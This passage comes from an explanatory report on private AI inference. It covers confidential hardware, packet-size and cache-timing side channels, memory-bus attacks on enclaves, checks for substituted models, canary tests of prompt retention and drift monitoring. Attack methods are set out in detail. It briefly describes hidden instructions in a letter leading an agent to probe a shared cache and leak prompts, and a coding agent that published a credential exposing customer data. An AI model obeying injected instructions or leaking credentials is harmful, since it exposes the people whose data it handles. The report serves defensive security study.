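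In confidential mode, each exchange between GPUs takes an extra 10–15 microseconds, and each token requires many exchanges. Blackwell's switches can normally add up partial results from different GPUs, but in confidential mode they carry only ciphertext and can't do the addition. Splitting a model across fewer GPUs therefore tends to reduce the performance loss.

Starting a server is also much slower. *The Serialized Bridge*, by Yin and Wang, reports that loading a model took 34 times as long in tests, although better software recovered most of the loss. A provider that starts extra servers at busy times would notice this more than the bank's clerk would.

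Processors and GPUs that support inline encryption could remove the bounce buffer by encrypting the connection directly. Even without inline encryption, confidential hardware slows a well-run service by a few per cent, whereas homomorphic encryption slows the same kind of model by a factor of thousands. Speed is no longer a good reason to reject confidential hardware for most uses.

### What outsiders can inspect

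*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple, Google and Meta all run services of this kind. The services differ in how much of their software independent researchers can examine. *OpenPcc* compares several systems using public evidence available in 2026.

| System | Whose hardware vouches for the software | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's, in the original design | The software images, but only part of the source and build process |
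| Google Private AI Compute | AMD's and Google's | Neither the software images nor the source |
| OpenPcc (research prototype) | Intel's and NVIDIA's | The source and the build process |

Apple's public log lets researchers examine the software its servers run, which is a strong safeguard against a hidden logging program. Researchers can't rebuild all of that software from source, so they have to analyse compiled code to see what some parts do. Google's users also get a signed report containing a fingerprint of the software, but without the software itself they can't independently tell whether it logs data.

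This comparison comes from the designers of a competing system, and it isn't entirely consistent. They criticise Google for controlling both the service and the hardware that attests to it, yet give it the top score for keeping the two separate. Their criticism of Apple also applies better to Apple's own chips than to its newer servers. NVIDIA now says its confidential GPUs will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, so part of the attestation evidence would come from a company other than Apple.

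Meta's service is called Private Processing. Newer commercial offerings include Cohere's Model Vault (September 2026) and OpenAI's Private Inference, which has been in a limited customer pilot since 25 November 2026.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali at OpenAI, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support safety checks as well as privacy. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, a separate system called Private Safety Processing shows the company only an alert's category and severity by default.

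Before relying on any of these services, the bank should ask whether its auditors can obtain the exact software the service runs, rebuild it from source, and delay an update until they have examined it. A certificate or a signed report can't replace that access.

### Trusting the chip maker and the update signer

Critics object that confidential hardware only moves trust from the provider to the chip maker. NVIDIA, for example, designs the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the reference measurements and runs a service that checks reports against them. Much of the firmware is closed source. A false report could look genuine if someone stole a manufacturer's signing keys or planted a flaw before the chip left the factory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list both as risks.

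Whoever signs software updates has similar power. If the client automatically accepts every new fingerprint on the provider's list, the provider can later approve a logging version. The client's first check, however careful, does not protect against this.

Defenders reply that an attacker would usually need help from more than one company. The provider has the encrypted requests but can't forge the chip's signature, and the chip maker can forge a signature but doesn't normally receive the requests. *OpenPcc* relies on this separation even if the provider and cloud operator cooperate. A public log also makes it harder to target one customer secretly, because a special version for that customer would have to appear in the log.

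Confidential hardware with remote attestation protects well against a curious engineer or a stolen password, which are the threats most customers have to worry about. It is less convincing when one company makes the chip, runs the service and signs the updates. It also offers limited protection from governments. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, as are Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so US courts could have power over both the chip maker and the provider.

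A public log helps only if someone examines new versions before clients accept them. The bank could insist on a waiting period for auditing, but when an update fixes a flaw that attackers already know about, each day of waiting would leave the bank's prompts on vulnerable servers.

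## What leaks although the data is encrypted

Encryption hides a message's contents, but not its size or timing. Confidential hardware doesn't change this, because the model's answer still leaves the protected machine as a series of packets, and anyone along the route can measure their size and timing.

### The length of each packet

A chatbot usually streams its answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. The ciphers that TLS commonly uses add a constant number of bytes to each message. Suppose the constant is 120 bytes, every word is one token, and each letter or space takes one byte. The bank's assistant might answer the clerk's overdraft question in either of these ways:

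| Answer | Packet sizes in bytes |
|---|---|
| The customer qualifies | 123, 129, 130 |
| The customer does not qualify | 123, 129, 125, 124, 128 |

An eavesdropper who subtracts 120 gets the length of every word, which is enough to tell yes from no because so few answers are likely. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn such lengths back into sentences. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

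In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried only to identify a conversation's topic, which can work even when a service sends several tokens per packet. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision (how many flagged conversations are really on the topic) with recall (how many on-topic conversations are flagged).

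Real eavesdroppers would be looking for much rarer conversations, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker would catch 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is uncertain because, judging by the reported figures, each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions. A single false alarm among them would have cut the projected precision at 20% recall from 100% to under 5%. However, the classifiers improved with more training data, and a government could collect far more than the two researchers did.

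In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole conversations, not just their topics, from medical and legal applications. The attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records the traffic that each conversation produces. A language model then writes text that fits the victim's traffic and resembles the closest recorded examples. This recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation, measured by similarity to the original in wording and meaning. Zhang and colleagues also examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found that only one had full defences.

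*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 60,000 exchanges with ten fairly small open models. From the traffic alone, a classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time and which of six kinds of request was made 76.7% of the time. For teams of AI agents, it identified the type of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. These figures probably overstate what an eavesdropper could do in practice, because the attacker knew every possible category in advance and the exchanges used only 60 different prompts.

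The hospital's traffic leaks much less. The hospital's classifier returns one number per patient, so if the vendor always uses the same number of digits, packet sizes reveal only how many patients the hospital submitted.

### Speculative decoding

Many services generate text faster through speculative decoding. A small model, or a search through stored text, guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. The service sends several tokens together in a large packet if the guesses are right, and only one token in a small packet if they are wrong. The pattern of large and small packets depends on the answer, and therefore on the question.

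*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag et al., 2024) tested this with 50 medical questions whose patterns the attacker had recorded beforehand. When the model was set to vary its wording only a little, the attacker identified the question 77.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the decoding technique. The 77.6% result came from a realistic test on a server more than 1,500 miles away, where accuracy fell to 24% when the model varied its wording more. Guessing would succeed 2% of the time. When users rephrased the questions, the attacker's best results were between 19% and 40%.

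Timing alone can also leak information about a conversation. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) identified conversation topics on open-source systems with over 90% precision. But network delays make timing unreliable. On the remote server, Wei and colleagues identified only 14.4% of questions from timing, compared with 77.6% from packet sizes.

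### What padding and batching cost

A provider can add meaningless bytes to each packet (padding), send several tokens together (batching) or insert fake packets. The first three rows below use the combined measure from *Whisper Leak*. The remaining rows show the share of medical questions the attacker identified when the service used REST, the decoding technique that leaked most.

| Countermeasure | Before | After | Cost |
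|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra bytes per packet |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small bursts |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2–3 times the traffic |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | 100% | 27% | Up to 8.7 times the text bytes |
| Batches of 20 decoding steps | 100% | 52% | Longer waits between bursts |
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | 100% | 2% | 230 times the text bytes |

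The *Whisper Leak* rows come from models on which the countermeasures worked unusually badly. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections after McDonald and Bar Or warned them. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each streamed message. Microsoft judged in its blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) that this had reduced the danger on Azure to a level that is "no longer a practical risk". The attack's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but small differences matter a lot when the target is rare. In an earlier test of the same model, a score of 93.4% corresponded to a projected precision of only 2.3% when the attacker tried to catch 10% of the target conversations. Microsoft's judgement is therefore plausible for mass surveillance, but less reassuring for a journalist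 whom a government already suspects, because the topic is much less rare in that person's conversations.

Fixed-size packets are a better defence. Even with the factor of 230, a 100-token answer would need at most about 100 kilobytes, which any office connection can handle. An observer could still see the number of packets and their timing. To hide those too, the bank could turn streaming off and receive each answer in one padded message. At 50 tokens a second, the clerk would wait two seconds for a 100-token answer.

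### Shared prompt caches

An answer starts sooner when the provider can reuse cached keys and values from an earlier request that begins with the same text. If customers share a cache, one of them can guess how another's prompt begins, send that text, and time the reply. A fast reply to a prompt that starts with a person's name and account number would mean somebody had recently asked about that person. An attacker can reconstruct more of the prompt by extending correct guesses a little at a time.

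In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected prompt caching at eight, seven of which, including OpenAI, shared the cache among all customers. At least five providers then made changes, and providers now usually share a cache only within one customer's account.

An intermediary can undo this separation. OpenRouter passes its users' requests to many providers under its own account, so each provider treats all those users as one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found that in late 2025, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept caches separate for direct customers but shared them between OpenRouter users. The rate of cache hits between different OpenRouter users was 100% at Groq and 4.8% at OpenAI. Caches were separate again for users who supplied their own provider key through OpenRouter.

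Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, found that the time difference is easiest to detect when the shared text is long, the model is large and the server is quiet. On a busy server, waiting times hide it almost completely. But an attacker can choose a quiet hour, so a provider shouldn't rely on heavy traffic to hide the difference.

Separating accounts also doesn't separate the bank's clerks from one another. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, point out a further danger with AI agents, which send requests nobody reviews. Instructions hidden in a customer's letter could make an agent probe the cache for other prompts in the bank's account and pass on what it learns.

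One system lets all requests share a cache, but when a response reuses text cached by another request, the system delays it until it would have been ready without that text. This reduced an attacker's advantage, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty), from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. The system kept 98.4% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing, whereas separating accounts kept 94.5%. The slower responses started up to a quarter of a second later.

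Delaying only the request that hits the cache would not hide the cache hit if other customers could detect the work it saves. Sun and Xiao therefore tested whether a long prompt measurably slowed other requests on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services, and found no sign that it did.

Other designs separate only some of the cached text. *CacheSolidarity*, which isolates text that several users reuse in a suspicious way, achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than giving every user a separate cache. *Mirage* (2026) notes that designs that try to recognise sensitive text must recompute everything they mark as sensitive. They could also miss some sensitive text. The simplest policy is to erase the cache after every request, as *OpenPcc* does, but the server then has to process a long conversation from the beginning each time the clerk adds a line.

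### Tapping a protected machine's memory

Current Intel and AMD servers encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory, but writing the same value to the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the wires between the processor and the memory can therefore see when values repeat, match the ciphertexts with those of known values and work out some secrets, including cryptographic keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to a decision to protect much more memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes, while the server design covers a terabyte.

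Three attacks published in autumn 2025 exploited physical access to memory:

| Attack | Memory type | Affected technology | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Under $50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

WireTap mainly reads secrets, while Battering RAM mainly tampers with data, according to The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail matters most for new AI servers because it works on the newer memory type and costs so little. An earlier estimate put equipment of this kind at $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and the attack then takes about three minutes (Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025)). A cloud operator's own staff may already have both, though an outside intruder would struggle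 to get them.

Chuang and colleagues took an Intel machine with all current security updates and extracted the key that authenticates its attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report for any computer. The bank's safety then depends on the keys staying secret in every genuine processor of that type, including ones that criminals have bought and opened at home. The attacker would still have to route the bank's requests to the fake server, which a dishonest provider or cloud operator could do.

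The researchers passed NVIDIA's check without breaking the isolation inside its GPUs. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, while running the work with no protection. They could do this because they had already defeated the attestation of the processor that was supposed to control the GPU.

None of the chip makers thinks its product should stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel also recommends an optional integrity mode for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it has indicated that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the company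 plans no fix. NVIDIA's published security claims had already excluded sophisticated physical attacks, although the equipment needed here is simple enough for a hobbyist to assemble from second-hand parts.

The main response in 2026 has been to check where a server is. Some blockchain services that rely on confidential hardware now require evidence that a server is in a known data centre, or plan to accept only listed processors. Chuang and colleagues report no measured slowdown. But the customer again has to trust the data centre's guards and staff, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company can probably accept this. Location checks don't help a provider whose model runs in a customer's own building.

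### What the answers reveal about the model

Private inference hides the client's queries, but enough answers can still reveal the model. For example, the hospital could use raw risk scores to work out its vendor's weights. Encryption makes this harder to prevent because the vendor can't see that someone is submitting made-up patient records. Limiting the number of requests wouldn't help, since one ciphertext can hold data for hundreds of patients. The vendor could return only "low", "medium" or "high" risk, which would slow copying but make the result less useful to doctors.

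Features that speed up a service can reveal more than its answers do. REST takes its guesses about upcoming tokens from a store of existing text, so any tokens that arrive together as a correct guess must appear in that store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations by prompting the model to continue phrases they had already found. Padding can't prevent this because the attacker is the client and sees the decrypted answer. Wei and colleagues recommend filling such stores only with public or anonymised text.

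Gu and colleagues inferred from response times that one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into vectors, was a decoder-only transformer, a detail OpenAI had not disclosed. The model answered faster when a prompt began like an earlier one but ended differently, and only decoder-only transformers can reuse earlier computation in this way.

### Which leaks affect which methods

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation avoid most of these leaks because the servers perform the same operations whatever the data contains. They still don't hide who sent a request or when, as *OpenPcc* points out, and a client that shares its decrypted CKKS results can expose its own key. The table assumes a language model that sends its answer one token at a time.

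| Leak | Homomorphic encryption | Multi-party computation | Scrambled or noisy inputs | Confidential hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes and timing | Only the number of tokens | Only the number of tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Speculative decoding | Only if the client reveals which guesses were right | Only if the machines reveal which guesses were right | Yes, if the service uses it | Yes, if the service uses it |
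| Shared prompt cache | No, for encrypted text | No, for secret-shared text | Yes, if two clients' altered prompts match | Yes, unless the server separates, hides or erases cached text |
| Tapping memory | No | Only by tapping enough machines to combine the shares | Yes, but the operator can already read the altered values | Yes |
| Copying the model through its answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

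## Checking which model ran and what was kept

A bank that hides its prompts on the network and from the cloud operator may still not know which model answered them. The provider might advertise a 70-billion-parameter model but serve a smaller one, or a compressed copy that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed copy needs about a quarter of the memory and usually gives similar answers, so the bank's staff would probably not notice. The provider could also keep the prompts despite promising not to. The bank has to monitor the provider to detect a substituted model or retained prompts.

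### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof can convince the client that the provider computed an answer correctly, without revealing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights but doesn't disclose them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that output from the client's input.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a server multiplies a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) by one with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2), and returns the rows (7, 10) and (15, 6). The client picks a random vector, say (3, 2). Multiplying the second matrix by it gives (11, 19), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (41, 57). Multiplying the server's answer by (3, 2) also gives (41, 57), so the answer passes. If the server had changed the 10 to 11, the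 last step would have given (43, 57) and the answer would have failed. For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, this check needs about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

The client needs both matrices for this check, but the provider wants to hide the weights. Proof systems encode the matrices as polynomials and reduce the claim about the whole product to claims about the polynomials' values at random points. The client can check the weight polynomial's value against the commitment. For non-linear steps such as softmax, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a precomputed table.

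*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proves a full pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A GPU runs the same pass without a proof in under a second, so proving is thousands of times slower. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a pass through GPT-2, a far smaller model, in less than 25 seconds.

The bank's clerk wouldn't have to wait for the proof, because the provider could answer at once and prove a random selection of answers overnight. The hospital's classifier uses forty multiplications per patient, so proving every result would be easy.

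A proof shows that the answer came from the committed weights, but not that those are the weights the provider advertised. The bank can check this for a public model by computing the commitment itself, but if the model is secret, the provider could commit to the compressed copy from the start. The provider also needs the prompt to make the proof, and the proof doesn't prevent the provider from storing it.

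Remote attestation adds far less overhead, but it doesn't necessarily identify the model that the software loads. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an audit of six inference systems that use trusted execution environments, which found nine recurring types of failure. In some cases, verification could succeed with the wrong model, or without evidence that the CPU and GPU had worked on the same request.

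### Recomputing a sample

An auditor who has the weights can rerun some requests and compare the results, but they won't match exactly. Computers round as they add, and GPUs add numbers in an order that depends on the chip and the number of simultaneous requests. With three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The auditor therefore has to allow small differences but still detect a compressed model.

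*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider send each answer with a numerical fingerprint made from the largest values in the model's last layer. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. To check the fingerprint, the auditor processes the question and the finished answer in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again. In tests on models of up to about ten billion parameters, the method detected changes of model, prompt and numerical precision with 100% accuracy.

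A fingerprint of this kind shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could let a cheap model write the answer and then run the advertised model over it once to get a valid fingerprint. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks the words themselves. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed, which almost completely determines the token the advertised model should choose at each step. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly.

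The auditor should choose which requests to check only after the answers have arrived. Otherwise, the provider could run the right model only for those requests. The auditor also has to see the chosen prompts in plaintext, which the bank might allow for a few invented questions but not for customers' files. If the model is secret, the bank can't do the check itself and needs an auditor the provider trusts with the weights.

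### Testing the answers alone

If the provider supplies no proof or fingerprint, the client can compare the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both sources and measure their similarity position by position. They add the average similarity within each group and subtract twice the average similarity between the groups. If answers from the same source agree in 60% of positions and answers from different sources agree in 50%, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. If the models are identical, the result should be close to zero. To estimate how far from zero it could be by chance, they repeatedly regroup the answers at random and recalculate it.

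With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models), each offering one of four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two. The differences don't prove deception, because a formatting error or an unusual sampling setting can have the same effect as compression.

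*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of substitution among unofficial resellers of commercial models. The researchers identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and examined three in detail. The resellers failed 45.83% of the tests that checked whether they were serving the model they named. This figure isn't the rate of substitution across the whole market, and certainly not in the models' official services.

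Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) list several ways around output tests in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* A provider can recognise test prompts and answer only those honestly, or use the substitute for a random share of requests. Partial substitution is particularly hard to detect from answers alone. If the provider substitutes a tenth of its answers, the measure described above falls to a hundredth of its former size, so the client needs roughly a hundred times as many samples. Recomputing individual requests copes much better, assuming that it always recognises a substituted answer:

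| Share of answers from a substitute | Requests to recompute for a 99% chance of catching one | Samples for an output test, compared with full substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 4 times as many |
| 10% | 44 | 100 times as many |
| 1% | 459 | 10,000 times as many |

### Planting secrets to test retention

None of these checks can detect whether a prompt was stored, because storing it doesn't change the answer. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, instead put canary tokens in two million prompts. These are secrets planted to reveal whether anyone uses them. The company found three breaches, prompt theft and ignored retention settings.

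The tests ran from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), Dragos could match each use of these secrets to the prompt, model, router and privacy setting involved. It also traced about 2,000 routes with image links that revealed the address of any system that opened them, and with faulty requests whose error messages exposed each intermediary. Several hundred routes included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

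#### Thieves and resellers

In the largest breach, attackers stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, some of which the attackers tested within hours. Some keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived, though this has not been confirmed. If so, they would have obtained these keys even if the provider had never stored a prompt.

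In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention flag. None of the three providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, but Dragos inferred this because the same systems handled both the planted and the real requests.

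Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one inference marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and read what customers sent. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes a seller in France who took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. This person also tested planted AWS keys, one of which had arrived through a separate router that forwarded some traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so a customer could have received the correct model's answer to an altered prompt.

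#### Links that reappeared

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab had fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention. Prompts sent to American companies that host the lab's models also triggered this fetching.

A fetch right after a request shows that a program extracted the link, but not that anyone stored the prompt. Delayed visits are more convincing evidence of storage. Twenty-four days after one request, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters to the provider, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. A large American provider was still visiting another link more than two months after a single request.

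In a summary quoted in *Privacy Violations in LLMs* (Schneier, 2026), Dragos writes that providers "appeared not to honor customer privacy settings or published policies" in multiple cases. Dragos chose which services to test, so its results don't show how common leaks are across the industry.

Dragos did not name the Chinese lab. On 24 November MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, acknowledged that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged the links and automatically opened some of them. Some of the affected requests were marked for zero retention, according to the company's notice as summarised in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). MiniMax reported recording only links and IP addresses, and has since deleted the links and disabled the mechanism where it has confirmed the problem. A private link can still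 give access to a whole document, and logging data for security still means storing it.

#### What OpenRouter did

OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many providers, responded on 22 November by removing three providers and taking 125 endpoints off its list of those eligible for zero-retention requests. Some of the endpoints were removed as a precaution, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), so 125 is not a count of proven violations. The company also said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It hasn't named the three providers it removed, and they may not be the three that Dragos found compromised.

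OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests continuously, check where providers forward requests, and require assurances before restoring an endpoint. It also links to notices from three companies, including Together AI, whose *Security event* (2026) confirms a leak of some customers' prompts from June and July. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that the company had stored samples for software testing and that its AI coding agent then published a credential that gave access to them. The intruder's download included five planted credentials.

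A contract does not guarantee that a supplier will keep no data. Kang cites a disclosure by Notion, which makes workplace software, that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite agreeing by contract to zero retention. A breach at Fireworks then exposed some Notion AI chats, as Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*.

### Why no outside test can prove deletion

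If someone uses a key planted in a canary prompt, that proves the prompt was kept or copied, but an unused key is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Suppose a provider secretly keeps one prompt in a thousand, and somebody eventually uses one in a hundred of the stored secrets. Ten thousand planted prompts would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the copying. If the provider stores prompts for training and nobody ever tries the keys, no number of canaries will reveal the storage.

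No test of a server's answers, however elaborate, can show whether the provider kept the prompts. Two servers could run the same software, except that one also writes every prompt to a disk it never reads. Both would give the same answers to every possible request, so a client who sees only the answers couldn't tell them apart. Deleting one copy in front of an auditor doesn't prove that none remain, because the provider could have made another beforehand.

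Small devices are a partial exception. An owner who knows a device's total memory can fill it with random data and ask the device to return all of that data, which leaves no room for an old secret. This method doesn't work for a cloud provider, which can always add another disk.

### Proving what the software cannot do

The alternative is to use formal verification to prove mathematically, in advance, that the server's software has no way to keep or release the prompt. The proof covers every execution allowed by its assumptions, not only the cases that a tester or auditor thought of. Attestation must then show that the server is running the verified program.

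Verity, one of two early systems Kang presents, runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Verity's proof shows that each successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. This rules out an error in which a server reuses memory and one patient's record affects the answer to the next client. Ordinary memory-safety checks can miss this error because the program has permission to read that memory.

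Bastion uses an existing program, llama2.c, without modifying it. Its proof shows that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the Llama-2-7B format. Because it covers the compiled file, the client doesn't have to trust the compiler to translate the source code faithfully. Unlike Verity, Bastion doesn't aim to prove that the answers are correct.

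Two incidents in November 2026 show why these guarantees would be useful even on confidential hardware. Attackers exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used inference program, on a server belonging to NEAR AI. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attackers could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. According to Kang, an attacker could also read requests at Phala, even though the hardware worked as designed.

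Commercial inference programs are much harder to verify than llama2.c, a small program that runs one model on an ordinary processor. They divide work among GPUs, combine many customers' requests and change frequently, and each change may require a new proof. The guarantee also depends on the chip, the attestation keys and whatever receives the program's output.

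## Monitoring whether predictions are still good

A classifier can become less accurate after deployment even if its software stays the same, because the hospital's patients, laboratories and treatments keep changing. During the thirty-day wait for outcomes, a monitor can look for drift or estimate accuracy from inputs and predictions alone. Both are useful, but neither can detect every harmful change.

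### What can change

Let x stand for a patient's forty numbers and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient returns within thirty days and 0 otherwise. The probability of any combination of x and y is p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y given x), where p(x) describes which patients the hospital treats and p(y given x) describes how likely each kind of patient is to return.

| Change | What it means | Example at the hospital |
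|---|---|---|
| Data-quality fault | The recorded x is wrong, late or missing | The laboratory starts reporting glucose in different units |
| Input drift | p(x) changes, but p(y given x) does not | A new geriatric ward brings in older patients |
| Label drift | p(y) changes, but p(x given y) does not | Readmissions double, but the patients who return are of the same kinds as before |
| Concept drift | p(y given x) changes | Nurses start phoning patients after discharge, and fewer return |
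| Performance loss | The predictions become less accurate | The classifier misses more of the patients who return |

The three kinds of drift in the table largely follow the taxonomy in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025), but other papers use different names. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) calls input drift "virtual" and concept drift "real". *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions, so a dashboard with that heading may not measure actual outcomes.

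Label drift can worsen a classifier's calibration (the match between predicted and actual probabilities) without changing its discrimination (how well it ranks patients by risk). Suppose the readmission rate rises from 10% to 20%, but the characteristics of patients who return, and of those who don't, stay the same. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of returning are then 2.25 times as high. The ranking stays the same, but a patient with a score of 20% now has a 36% risk.

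Drift doesn't always make a model's predictions worse. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on records from each later half-year. The data shifted over time, but the model's performance hardly fell.

A model's predictions can also get worse without visible input drift. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a 2026 paper, simulates a gradual change in the data of a classifier with 22 inputs. The classifier's precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the input monitors gave a reliable warning, and statistical tests found no significant change in the three most influential inputs.

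### From choosing a measure to fixing the problem

In their November 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages. The table applies them to the hospital.

| Stage | Task at the hospital | Usual degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Choose the measures, a reference period and thresholds for alerts | People choose the measures, and software helps set thresholds |
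| Observe | Record inputs, predictions and outcomes | Partly automatic |
| Detect | Compare recent patients with the reference period | Mostly automatic |
| Notify | Alert whoever is responsible | Alerts are automatic, but people have to read the dashboards |
| Analyse | Find out whether the cause lies in the patients, the laboratory or the classifier | Mostly manual |
| Respond | Correct the data, retrain the classifier or stop using it | Partly automatic |

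The right response depends on the cause. If the laboratory has changed its units, the hospital should convert the values back. Retraining on a mixture of old and new units could make the classifier worse. Finding the cause was the most common difficulty in the review, reported by 31 sources, followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills, reported by 30.

There is little evidence that monitoring works in practice. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report evaluations in live use. Only two of the 94 sources monitor concept drift.

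### Measuring drift

Suppose half of the patients in the reference period were under 50, 30% were between 50 and 70, and 20% were older. Last month the shares were 40%, 30% and 30%. The population stability index (PSI) compares each old share p with the new share q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

For these patients, the PSI is (−0.1) × ln 0.8 + 0 × ln 1 + 0.1 × ln 1.5, or about 0.063. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change. These cut-offs don't account for sample size. If the hospital used ten age groups and had only 50 recent patients, chance alone would produce an average PSI of roughly 0.18.

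The PSI also ignores how far apart the groups are. The earth mover's distance measures how far patients would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Here, a tenth of the patients would have to move two age groups, so the distance is 0.2 groups. If they had to move only one group, it would be 0.1.

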